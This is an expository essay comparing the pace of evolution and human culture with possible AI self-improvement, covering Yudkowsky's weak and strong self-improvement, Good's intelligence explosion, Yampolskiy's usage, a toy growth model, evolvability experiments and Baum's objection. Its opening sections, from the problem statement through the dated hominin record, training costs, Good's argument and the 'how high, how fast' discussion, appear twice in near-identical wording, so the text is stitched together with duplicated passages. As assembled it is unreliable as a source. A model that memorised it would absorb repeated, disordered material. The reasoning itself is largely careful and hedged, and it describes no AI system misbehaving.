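# Weak and strong self-improvement: whether the pace of evolution and culture limits how fast AI could improve itself

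## The question and the processes being compared

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), self-improvement means that an AI system does some of the work of making AI, and particularly itself, better. People have argued for decades about how quickly this could happen. The process can be compared with natural selection, which produced the human brain, and with human culture, which produced science and computers. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called both "weakly self-improving", because what they build gets better while the process doing the building stays about the same. An AI would be "strongly self-improving" if its gains made it better at producing further gains.

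Natural selection took millions of years to get from early hominins (the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees) to modern humans. Modern humans then took tens of thousands of years to invent computers. Successive generations of AI models are at most a few years apart, and lately often only months. The question is whether we can infer anything from the first two time scales about how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought they set no limit on it, which many people find hard to accept.

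### Natural selection and culture

Natural selection requires that individuals differ (variation), that offspring resemble their parents because they carry the same genes (inheritance), and that some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). Under these conditions, gene variants that help their carriers reproduce become more common. Suppose a tenth of a population carries a variant that gives its carriers 1% more surviving offspring. In the simplest model, the share in the next generation is 0.1 × 1.01 / 1.001, or about 10.09%. This small increase compounds over generations. The process involves no foresight. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and, as Yudkowsky stresses, selection builds a feature only if each stage gives an immediate reproductive advantage. Intelligence had to evolve in the same way, presumably because predicting and manipulating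 the world, including other hominids, helped its owners reproduce.

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that people learn from one another and add to over generations. A child who learns to count does not have to invent numbers, and may have time as an adult to invent bookkeeping. This process can be much faster than selection because an idea can reach strangers within a lifetime and people can look for solutions on purpose. Yudkowsky attributes the exponential growth of culture to the fact that knowing more makes it easier to learn more. Human brains stayed essentially the same during this growth.

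Learning from others does not guarantee fast progress, though. The Natural History Museum's *Homo erectus our ancient ancestor* describes the handaxe, a stone tool worked on two sides and first made by the extinct species *Homo erectus*. Toolmakers kept making handaxes for more than a million years.

### The dated record

Researchers keep revising the dates, and the oldest, the split between the human and chimpanzee lines, is the least settled. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, while *Earliest evidence of hominin bipedalism in Sahelanthropus tchadensis* gives roughly 6 to 8 million. The disagreement is partly about which fossils count as hominins, members of the human line. *Parting ways* uses three possible minimum ages for the split, 4.4, 6.2 and 7.2 million years, depending on how old a fossil one accepts as a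 hominin. The oldest minimum is based on *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, found in deposits 7.1 to 7.34 million years old. If that species was a hominin, the split happened earlier than the genetic estimate of 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago.

The next steps are better established. *Parting ways* dates the first fossils of *Australopithecus*, a genus of small-brained upright walkers, to about 4.2 million years ago, with an estimated origin slightly earlier. *Homo erectus* appeared in Africa about two million years ago, according to the Natural History Museum. That date may need revising, because Nield (2026) reported a find relevant to the species in *New Fossil Confirms a Human Ancestor Appeared 200,000 Years Earlier Than Expected*.

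*Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) puts *Homo sapiens* in Africa for over 300,000 years, with the earliest individuals at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. That makes "tens of thousands of years" from modern humans to computers look too short. Yudkowsky counts about fifty thousand years of modern human intelligence, and starting from the oldest fossils of our species makes that six times as long. Starting from signs of recognisably modern behaviour gives a figure in between. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* reports art and complex networks linking several communities by 100,000 years ago, and domesticated plants and animals by 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. From any of these starting points, culture was much faster than the millions of years of evolution before it and much slower than the turnover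 of AI models.

| Step | When (years ago) | Time to the next step (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split from the chimpanzee line | 5.5–8 million | 1.3–3.8 million |
| First *Australopithecus* fossils | about 4.2 million | about 2.2 million |
| *Homo erectus* | about 2 million | about 1.7 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | over 300,000 | about 290,000 |
| Farming | 12,000–10,000 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Writing | about 5,000 | about 4,600 |
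| Modern experimental science | about 400 | about 300, to the first electronic computers |

The shrinking numbers in the last column are somewhat suspect because the rows mix species with inventions, and a different choice of milestones would give a different curve. The fossil dates are minimum ages, since a species almost certainly existed before its oldest known fossil. Members of a species can also vary widely. The Natural History Museum gives *Homo erectus* a brain size of 550 to 1,250 cubic centimetres, so no row stands for a single level of intelligence.

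### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers choose the network's layout, or architecture. The parameters start out random, and training sets them. For a language model, the training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word or piece of a word with the real one, and calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process through trillions of word-pieces. Later rounds of training reward answers that people rate highly or results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests.

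All this takes compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for the main training run is six operations per parameter per word-piece. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion word-pieces would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. More compute allows a bigger network or more data, which usually makes the model more capable.

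An ordinary training run automatically adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, but doesn't change the training method. Researchers change the method deliberately between runs by trying out new architectures, data and training rules, often on small models first, and keeping what works. Any comparison between AI and evolution depends on which of these two processes is taken to correspond to natural selection.

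### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines could take over the redesigning goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The most quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention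 people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good was also answering an objection from the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would not be worth the money, but thought it "fairly probable" that if someone could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. This is a claim about the difficulty curve, meaning how much effort each further step in ability takes, and Good gave little support for it.

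Some of Good's guesses have held up well. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. His prediction of an intelligence explosion is less well supported. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, but it doesn't follow that the improvement would be large or quick, or that the next machine could design a better one still.

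### How high, how fast and how hard

Arguments about an intelligence explosion often confuse three questions: how high intelligence can go, how fast it can rise once machines are helping to raise it, and how hard it is to create a generally intelligent machine in the first place. The answers can vary independently. Intelligence might have a ceiling only a little above human ability that an AI could reach in a week, or it might have no ceiling but take centuries to climb. Either could be true whether the first generally intelligent machine took ten years to build or a thousand.

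Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is unlikely to reach its limit at the human level. Humans were the first hominids clever enough for rapid cultural growth, and so the first able to ask where the limit is. That would be true wherever the limit was, so our being at this level is no evidence that evolution could go no further. Yudkowsky concedes that some basic bound could rule out anything smarter, but sees no evidence for one and thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if it fell exactly at the human level. This seems right to me, but a high limit is no evidence of how fast intelligence can increase.

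## The question and the processes being compared

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), self-improvement means that an AI system does some of the work of improving AI, particularly itself. People have argued for decades about how quickly this could happen. The process can be compared with natural selection, which produced the human brain, and with human culture, which produced science and computers. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called both "weakly self-improving" because what they build gets better while the processes themselves stay about the same. An AI would be "strongly self-improving" if its gains made it better at producing further gains.

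Natural selection took millions of years to get from the early hominids (species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, now usually called hominins) to modern humans, who then took tens of thousands of years to develop computers. Generations of AI models are at most a few years apart, and lately often only months. The question is whether the pace of evolution and culture is any guide to how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky argued that it sets no limit.

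### Natural selection and culture

Natural selection requires variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents because they carry the same genes) and differential reproduction (some variants leave more offspring than others). When all three hold, gene variants that help their carriers reproduce become more common. Suppose a tenth of a population carries a variant that gives its carriers 1% more surviving offspring. In the simplest model, the share in the next generation is 0.1 × 1.01 / 1.001, or about 10.09%, and these gains compound over generations. The process involves no foresight. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and, as Yudkowsky stresses, selection builds a feature only if each stage gives an immediate reproductive advantage. Intelligence had to arise under the same rule, presumably because predicting and manipulating the world, including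 other hominids, helped its owners reproduce.

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that people learn from one another and add to over generations. A child who learns to count does not have to invent numbers, and may have time as an adult to invent bookkeeping. Culture can advance much faster than natural selection because an idea can reach strangers within a lifetime and people can look for solutions on purpose. Yudkowsky attributes the exponential growth of culture to a feedback loop in which knowing more makes it easier to learn more. Human brains stayed essentially the same during this growth.

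But learning from others does not guarantee fast progress. The Natural History Museum's *Homo erectus our ancient ancestor* describes the handaxe, a two-sided stone tool that the extinct species *Homo erectus* was the first to make. Toolmakers kept making handaxes for more than a million years.

### The dated record

Researchers keep revising the dates, and the oldest, the split between the human and chimpanzee lines, is the least settled. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, put it at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *Earliest evidence of hominin bipedalism in Sahelanthropus tchadensis* gives roughly 6 to 8 million. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about which fossils belong on the human side. *Parting ways* uses three possible minimum ages for the split, 4.4, 6.2 and 7.2 million years, each based on different fossils. The oldest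 is based on *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, a species from deposits 7.1 to 7.34 million years old. If *Sahelanthropus* was a hominin, the split happened earlier than the 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago estimated from genomes.

The next steps are better established. *Parting ways* dates the first fossils of *Australopithecus*, a genus of small-brained upright walkers, to about 4.2 million years ago and estimates that the genus originated slightly earlier. *Homo erectus* appeared in Africa about two million years ago, according to the Natural History Museum. That date may need revising, because Nield (2026), in *New Fossil Confirms a Human Ancestor Appeared 200,000 Years Earlier Than Expected*, reported a find that seems relevant to the species.

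*Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Homo sapiens* has been present in Africa for over 300,000 years, with the earliest individuals at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. That makes "tens of thousands of years" from modern humans to computers look too short. Yudkowsky counts about fifty thousand years of modern human intelligence, and counting from the oldest fossils of the species makes the period six times as long. Counting from the first signs of recognisably modern behaviour gives a figure in between. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* puts art and complex networks linking several communities at 100,000 years ago or earlier, and domesticated plants and animals by 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. On any of these counts, culture took much less time than the millions of years of evolution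 before it, and much more than it takes for new AI models to replace old ones.

| Step | When (years ago) | Time to the next step (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split from the chimpanzee line | 5.5–8 million | 1.3–3.8 million |
| First *Australopithecus* fossils | about 4.2 million | about 2.2 million |
| *Homo erectus* | about 2 million | about 1.7 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | over 300,000 | about 290,000 |
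| Farming | 12,000–10,000 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Writing | about 5,000 | about 4,600 |
| Modern experimental science | about 400 | about 300, to the first electronic computers |

The shrinking numbers in the last column are somewhat suspect. The rows mix species with inventions, and a different choice of milestones would give a different curve. The fossil dates are minimum ages, since the first members of a species almost certainly lived before the oldest ones found. Members of a species also vary widely. The Natural History Museum gives *Homo erectus* a brain size of 550 to 1,250 cubic centimetres, so no row stands for a single level of intelligence.

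### How developers make an AI model

Researchers choose a modern AI model's architecture, which is the layout of its neural network. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, and training sets them. For a language model, the training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word or piece of a word with the real one, and calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over trillions of word pieces. Later rounds of training reward answers that people rate highly, or results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests.

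All this takes calculation, or compute, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for the main training run is six operations per parameter per word-piece. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion word-pieces of text would then take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. More compute allows a bigger network or more data, which usually makes the model more capable.

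An ordinary training run automatically adjusts a model's parameters without changing the training method. Researchers deliberately change the method between runs by trying new architectures, data and training rules, often on small models first, and keeping what works. Anyone who compares AI with evolution has to decide which of these two processes corresponds to natural selection, and the choice significantly affects the comparison.

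### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines could take over the redesigning goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. His better-known version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed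 to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good was also answering an objection from the physicist B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would not be worth the money, but thought it "fairly probable" that if someone could build one, doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. This is a claim about the difficulty curve, meaning how much effort each further step in ability takes, and Good gave no argument for it there.

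Some of Good's guesses have held up well. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. His prediction of an intelligence explosion has weaker support. By definition, the machine could design a better machine, but the definition does not establish that the improvement would be large or quick, or that the next machine could design a better one still.

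### How high, how fast and how hard

Arguments about an intelligence explosion often conflate three questions: how high intelligence can go, how fast it can rise once machines help raise it, and how hard it is to create a generally intelligent machine. Answering one does not settle the others. Intelligence might have a limit only a little above human ability that an AI could reach in a week, or it might have no limit but take centuries to rise. Either could be true whether the first generally intelligent machine took ten years to build or a thousand.

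Yudkowsky argues that the limit on intelligence is unlikely to be at the human level. Humans were the first hominids clever enough for rapid cultural growth, and so the first able to ask where the limit is. That would be true wherever the limit lay, so it is not evidence that evolution had reached it. Yudkowsky concedes that some basic bound could rule out anything smarter than humans, but he sees no evidence for one and finds it hard to believe that it would fall exactly at the human level. Even if he is right, how long AI would take to reach a higher level remains an open question.

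Yudkowsky was much less confident about getting started. By 2002, AI had a long record of broken promises, and the paper treats general intelligence as extremely hard to build. Self-improvement would help little at first, because a seed AI, Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to understand and improve its own design, would begin with little intelligence to apply to the job. Human programmers would therefore do nearly all the early work. AI has since come a long way, mostly through training large neural networks, and getting started is a less pressing worry now.

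Most of what follows is about speed, but Good's thesis depends on how much extra ability a mind gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) separates this thesis from the broader idea that AI will speed up the economy. For example, the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human minds, and got doubling times on the order of months. That growth is very fast, but nobody in the model is smarter than a human.

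Yudkowsky borrows a number from nuclear physics to describe this return. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. The paper sets out three positions on the equivalent number for intelligence:

- With *k* below 1 there is a "fizzle". Suppose an AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gets back only log(*w*). A million units return about 13.8, and reinvesting those raises the next return by about 0.000014.
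- With *k* slightly above 1 there is a "combustion". The world economy is already full of intelligent people reinvesting what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially. On this view AI raises the growth rate gradually, and no single system matters much.
- With *k* well above 1 there is an "explosion". People have never been able to spend the proceeds of science on bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so its growth should be much steeper than theirs.

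The speed of growth depends on both the return per round and the length of a round. The first human-made pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Doubling took that long because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons released late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same *k* from the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. He does not claim that minds behave like uranium, and the example provides no way to estimate *k* for an AI.

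Human history can be read as evidence for the combustion, because it shows how intelligent agents normally grow when they reinvest what they learn. It can also be read as evidence for the explosion, because it shows how they grow when they cannot modify their own brains. Which reading is better depends on what sort of self-improvement culture and evolution were.

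## Weak and strong self-improvement defined

To compare evolution, culture and AI, Yudkowsky divides each process into an improver, which makes the changes, and a content base, which the improver works on and accumulates. In human evolution, natural selection is the improver and the hominids' genes are the content base. In culture, the human brain is the improver and knowledge is the content base. His definitions of weak and strong self-improvement, written in 2002 and published in 2007, depend on which of these parts feeds back on the other.

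In weak self-improvement, the improver stands outside the content base and stays about equally capable. The feedback happens within the content base, where some gains make others easier. For example, algebra made calculus easier to discover without changing the brains that discovered it. Natural selection did not become more capable either, but Yudkowsky thinks evolution had similar feedback: each adaptation for intelligence or language opened up new possible designs and tended to increase the selection pressure for more such adaptations.

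In strong self-improvement, gains in the content base exert "direct positive feedback on the intelligence of the underlying improving process". Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with two programming jobs. Writing a chess program leaves the AI unchanged. The second job is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one, and a slightly different programmer will do the next job.

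Once an AI has improved one of its components, it is partly the cause of that component. If the AI later gets smarter, through its own work or its programmers', it may be able to improve the component again. Yudkowsky points out that this second round need not make a third possible. A process can therefore be strong in his sense and still die out. If the AI has taken over only a few small components, the extra gains will be small compared with what the programmers achieve.

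A seed AI's self-improvement can start very slowly, because the AI would begin as a feeble improver, whereas culture began with the human brain. Yudkowsky concludes that the pace of cultural growth sets neither a minimum speed for an AI's early progress nor a maximum speed for its later progress.

### A small growth model

A simple equation shows how much depends on the improver and how much on the difficulty of the work. Let *I* be the ability reached so far and *P* the power of the improver:

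dI/dt = 0.1 × P / I^d

Ability grows faster when the improver is more powerful, and *d* describes the difficulty curve. If *d* is 0, every step costs the same effort. If *d* is 2, doubling ability makes the next step four times as hard. If *d* is −1, each gain makes the next one easier. In the weak case *P* stays at 1, and in the strong case *P* equals *I*. Both start at *I* = 1, so they start at the same speed. By time 50 they have reached these levels:

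| Difficulty curve | Weak (P = 1) | Strong (P = I) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d = −1 (gains get easier) | about 148 | infinite by t = 10 |
| d = 0 (constant difficulty) | 6 | about 148 |
| d = 1 | about 3.3 | 6 |
| d = 2 (steeply rising difficulty) | about 2.5 | about 3.3 |

With constant difficulty, the weak process adds 0.1 per unit of time and ends at 1 + 5 = 6 after 50 units. The strong process grows in proportion to its current level and ends at e⁵, or about 148. When *d* is 2, the weak process follows I³ = 1 + 0.3t and ends at the cube root of 16, or about 2.5. The strong process follows I² = 1 + 0.2t and ends at the square root of 11, or about 3.3.

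The strong process is faster than the weak one in every row, but in the last row its growth isn't explosive, and its speed falls from 0.1 at the start to 0.03 at the end. It would need 495 units of time to reach ten times its starting ability, whereas a weak process with constant difficulty needs only 90. You therefore can't tell much about how fast a strong process is without knowing the difficulty curve.

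The two columns contain the same numbers, shifted by one row, because making the improver's power equal to ability has the same effect as lowering *d* by one. A growth curve alone therefore cannot show whether a process is weak or strong. Exponential growth could come from a constant improver whose work keeps getting easier, which is roughly how Yudkowsky explains culture, or from an improver that keeps getting better at work of constant difficulty. Telling them apart requires looking at how the process works.

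The model also reproduces the slow start. If difficulty is constant and ability begins at 0.01, a strong process working alone takes 46 units of time to reach an ability of 1. An outside improver with a constant power of 1, such as a team of human programmers, raises ability to the same level in 9.9 units.

Yudkowsky used a similar idea in the 2008 essay. A bond that pays $10 a year gives you $30 after three years if you spend the interest, but your money grows exponentially if you use the interest to buy more bonds. He did not think equations like this could describe a real self-improving AI. The equation above can't either, because ability is not really a single number and nobody knows what *d* would be.

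He expected that a process feeding back on itself in this way "should either flatline or blow up", because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The model only partly supports this. Steady exponential growth does require *d* to be exactly 0, but with any *d* above 0, a strong process keeps growing for ever at a falling percentage rate, which is neither a flatline nor an explosion. According to a popular definition in LessWrong's *recursive self improvement*, once an agent can improve its ability to improve itself, each step will yield exponentially more than the last. In the model this is true only if *d* is 0 or less.

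### Yampolskiy's usage

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses "weak" and "strong" differently in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015), which classifies programs by how they change themselves. Some rewrite their code without getting better at anything, as a computer virus does to avoid detection. Weak self-improvement makes a program better at its task, for example when a genetic algorithm tunes its parameters. Strong self-improvement is recursive, meaning each version should also be better at producing the next.

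Yampolskiy's "strong" is close to Yudkowsky's, but their meanings of "weak" differ considerably. Yampolskiy expects weak self-improvement to find the easy gains first and then reach diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's weak processes by definition have positive feedback in the content base, and his main example, culture, has sped up over thousands of years. The claim that weak self-improvement soon stalls is reasonable for Yampolskiy's genetic algorithms but clearly wrong for culture.

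In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a longer version of the paper, Yampolskiy (2015) wrote that a recursive system "gets better at getting better" and that in theory it would escape diminishing returns, with improvements becoming more substantial over time. The first claim can be true without the second. In the last row of the table, the strong improver becomes more than three times as powerful, but its rate of progress drops by about 70% because the work gets harder faster than the system improves. Whether a real system would escape diminishing returns is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle.

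### Sex and evolvability

Yudkowsky gives sex as an exception to the idea that natural selection is a constant improver. Before sex, the cycle was mutation, reproduction and selection. Sex added mating and recombination, the shuffling of genes from two parents. The genes that make this possible are part of the content base, and they altered the improver.

Experiments suggest that sex made selection more effective, at least under some conditions. In *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, Gray and Goddard (2012) compared yeast populations that differed only in whether they could have sex. The populations grew for 300 generations, and the sexual ones went through 11 rounds of sex. In a hot, salty environment, the sexual populations adapted further. Sex made no difference in a comfortable environment, where there was little to adapt to.

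Gray and Goddard also deleted a DNA-repair gene in some of the populations, which raised the mutation rate about tenfold. In the stressful environment, this seemed to hold back the asexual yeast but not the sexual yeast, probably because asexual organisms pass on all their genes together. A very useful mutation can carry harmful ones along with it, and useful mutations in different individuals cannot be combined. Recombination can separate useful mutations from harmful ones and bring useful ones together. The review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes another yeast study with the same pattern, in which harmful mutations spread through whole populations that did not recombine and disappeared from those that did.

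Populations can also evolve to produce useful variation more readily, an ability biologists call evolvability. Barnett, Meister and Rainey probably demonstrated this best in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025). Over three years, they required lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly, by mutation, between a form that makes large amounts of cellulose and a form that doesn't. When a lineage failed to switch in time, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving one.

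One of their four groups of lineages went through 80 of these switches and evolved something like a genetic toggle. A seven-letter stretch of DNA in one gene had become repeated. The cell's copying machinery tends to slip on repeats, adding or dropping a copy, and this turned the gene off or on again. The mutation rate at that spot rose about 10,000-fold, and the share of lineages dying out at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. Two other groups evolved a cruder solution by losing DNA repair genes, which raised mutation rates across the whole genome by 300 to 350 times.

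In these bacteria, gains in the content base made the improver more capable. The main gain was narrow, since the toggle helps a lineage switch between two forms it has already needed many times. But Barnett and colleagues found that lineages with the toggle were also more likely to pick up other useful mutations. Evolving the toggle also took a special arrangement in which selection acted on whole lineages as well as on individual cells. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) suggests that evolution could sometimes do better. It might pick up regularities shared by past environments, and so produce variation that is useful in new environments with the same regularities.

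But changes to the improver do not necessarily accumulate. In a long-running experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, six evolved mutation rates about 100 times their ancestor's. According to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, most of these lineages later evolved lower rates again. A strong process can keep going only if each change to the improver helps bring about the next, and none of these experiments shows that.

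Natural selection is not purely weak, because it has occasionally improved itself, and one of those improvements, sex, had large and lasting effects. But selection still seems to have been "roughly constant" during human evolution. Hominids reproduced sexually throughout this period, and there is no sign that their growing brains changed how mutation and selection worked.

### Writing, science and learning to learn

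Writing and the scientific method are harder to place. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky uses five levels instead of two: the process that builds the brain, the brain's own algorithms, discoveries about how to make discoveries, ordinary knowledge, and particular problems such as building a bridge. He calls the boundaries "semi-arbitrary". Science belongs on the middle level, and he says it changed the exponents of human progress.

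Inventing science sounds like a change to the improver, but the 2002 definitions do not say where the improver ends. If it is the bare brain, science is part of the content base and culture is weakly self-improving. If it also includes the brain's methods, notebooks and instruments, science made the improver more capable and culture is strongly self-improving, at least to some extent. Yudkowsky draws the line at the brain because he thinks its hidden algorithms contribute most of the improver's ability, and inventing science did not rewrite them.

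Population growth causes a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky notes that farming supported perhaps a hundred times as many people and eventually produced surpluses that could feed specialists. This greatly increased the total amount of thinking available for making discoveries without improving any individual brain. In the growth model, that raises *P*, just as a cleverer brain would. Yudkowsky's definition of a weak process requires only that the improver's "characteristic intelligence" stay roughly constant, so a process can still count as weak even if the amount of improving rises a lot.

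Hanson, the economist whose growth model came up earlier, asked whether changes to the improver had driven past growth. Yudkowsky had written that after rare changes such as sex or science, "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson took this as a prediction that the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with such changes. He listed five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and thought perhaps two fitted. For humans he counted three jumps of similar size: the arrival of our species, farming and industry. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. For industry, Hanson guessed that networks of specialists mattered more than a scientific way of thinking.

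Yudkowsky answered that growth is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more energy. It may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves than before, because the supply of rabbits is limited. He would rather measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. His point is fair for wolves, but it makes his claim much harder to test. Hanson reasonably asked why we should expect the next change to the improver to show up as a period of faster growth if past changes did not.

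A student who discovers that self-testing works better than rereading has learned a habit that speeds up all later learning. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, classed this kind of improvement as weak. He was replying in a mailing-list exchange to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had distinguished three depths at which a mind might modify itself. It could learn better high-level methods while its basic learning mechanisms stayed fixed, as human brains do. It could alter the properties of its neurons, or it could replace them with something else entirely. Yudkowsky counted only the last two as strong.

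This rule is workable for people, because we can't rewrite our neurons, but it is less clear for software. Yampolskiy also classes "learning to learn" as weak, and says that no working recursive self-improver existed in 2015. Yet in the same paper he credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, beginning with a 1987 thesis on a system that learns to improve its own learning algorithm. He also mentions a 2001 neural network by Sepp Hochreiter that learned a very good learning algorithm for one narrow class of problems. These systems seem to count as both weak and strong self-improvement.

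### The compiler that compiles itself

An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster without changing what it computes. Since a compiler is itself a program, you can run it on its own code. Yudkowsky guesses that this would give a single boost of something like 50%, and Yampolskiy guesses 20%, then 3%, then nothing after a few more rounds. The gains stop because the new compiler is faster but applies the same rules as the old one, so given the same source code, it finds only the improvements that have already been made.

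Yudkowsky denied in 2002 that a compiler improves itself when it speeds up its own code, because the program's design doesn't change. It may be more useful to say that the compiler has changed itself in a way that doesn't help it find further changes. The same increase in speed would help a system that searches through possible designs, because it could try more of them in the same time. So whether greater speed makes a system better at improving itself depends on whether it has more improvements to find.

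Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the 1980s, got further. It worked with rules of thumb, including rules for improving its rules. According to Yudkowsky, some of the modified rules worked noticeably better and even made a few more modifications, but then the process stalled. Although Eurisko had the structure of a strong process, it produced only the results of a weak one. Hanson reports that Lenat concluded AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat then spent years entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. On that view, Eurisko lacked knowledge, and a more flexible improver would not have helped much.

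Yudkowsky's 2002 paper already allowed for intermediate cases like this in its four stages of self-improvement. At the first, a program such as a compiler applies fixed routines until they find nothing more to improve. At the second, more computing power brings further gains, but each gain of the same size takes exponentially more of it. At the third, the AI can always see many small improvements, but only its programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds. At the fourth, its own improvements sometimes reveal new kinds too. Beyond these stages, he imagined open-ended self-improvement, in which the gains available at each level are always enough to reach the next without human help.

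### Baum's objection

In July 2006 Eric Baum, the author of *What is Thought?*, wrote on a mailing list that he saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. He argued from how minds are organised, suggesting that the top level of an intelligent system may be very simple and contain very little knowledge. He gave the example of a program in which many modules bid for the right to act and an auctioneer picks the highest bid. The auctioneer is a fixed piece of code that has no information about what the modules are doing, and all the cleverness is in the levels below it.

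Baum argued that even if you could keep improving the top level, you could probably get an equally powerful mind by leaving it alone and adding better modules underneath. He thought evolution and culture had done this. Evolution finds useful chunks that it can combine in new ways, and people have invented ways of thinking, such as the axiomatic method, that make them more intelligent "in a core way". If he is right, it shouldn't matter much that the top level never changes.

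Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, doubted that "top level" was a useful idea. The human brain seems to have several centres, including an old system for goals and a newer one for reflection. Baum had compared a clever top level to central planning, which fails because no planner can know enough. Yudkowsky replied that the analogy shows only that the top level can't be as smart as the whole system, not that the top level must be simple.

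His main reply was that an AI can apply its entire intelligence to improving itself, so it makes no difference to self-improvement whether the hard work happens at the top or the bottom, or which of them gets improved. This seems right, and it can be taken further. If some of the modules under Baum's auctioneer write better modules, every improvement to those makes the system better at improving itself, even though the auctioneer never changes. That is strong self-improvement by Yudkowsky's definition. Baum's example shows that a strong process can have a fixed part, but the distinction between weak and strong still holds.

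Yudkowsky also gave what he called a "cheap shot" reply, challenging people to think their neurons into running at 200 MHz instead of 200 Hz, or to think their minds onto a hundred times as much brain. Evolution designed the brain's algorithms as well as its hardware, so he expected equally large improvements to be possible in the algorithms, even if they are harder to picture. He concluded that a mind gains more power by changing itself at deeper levels.

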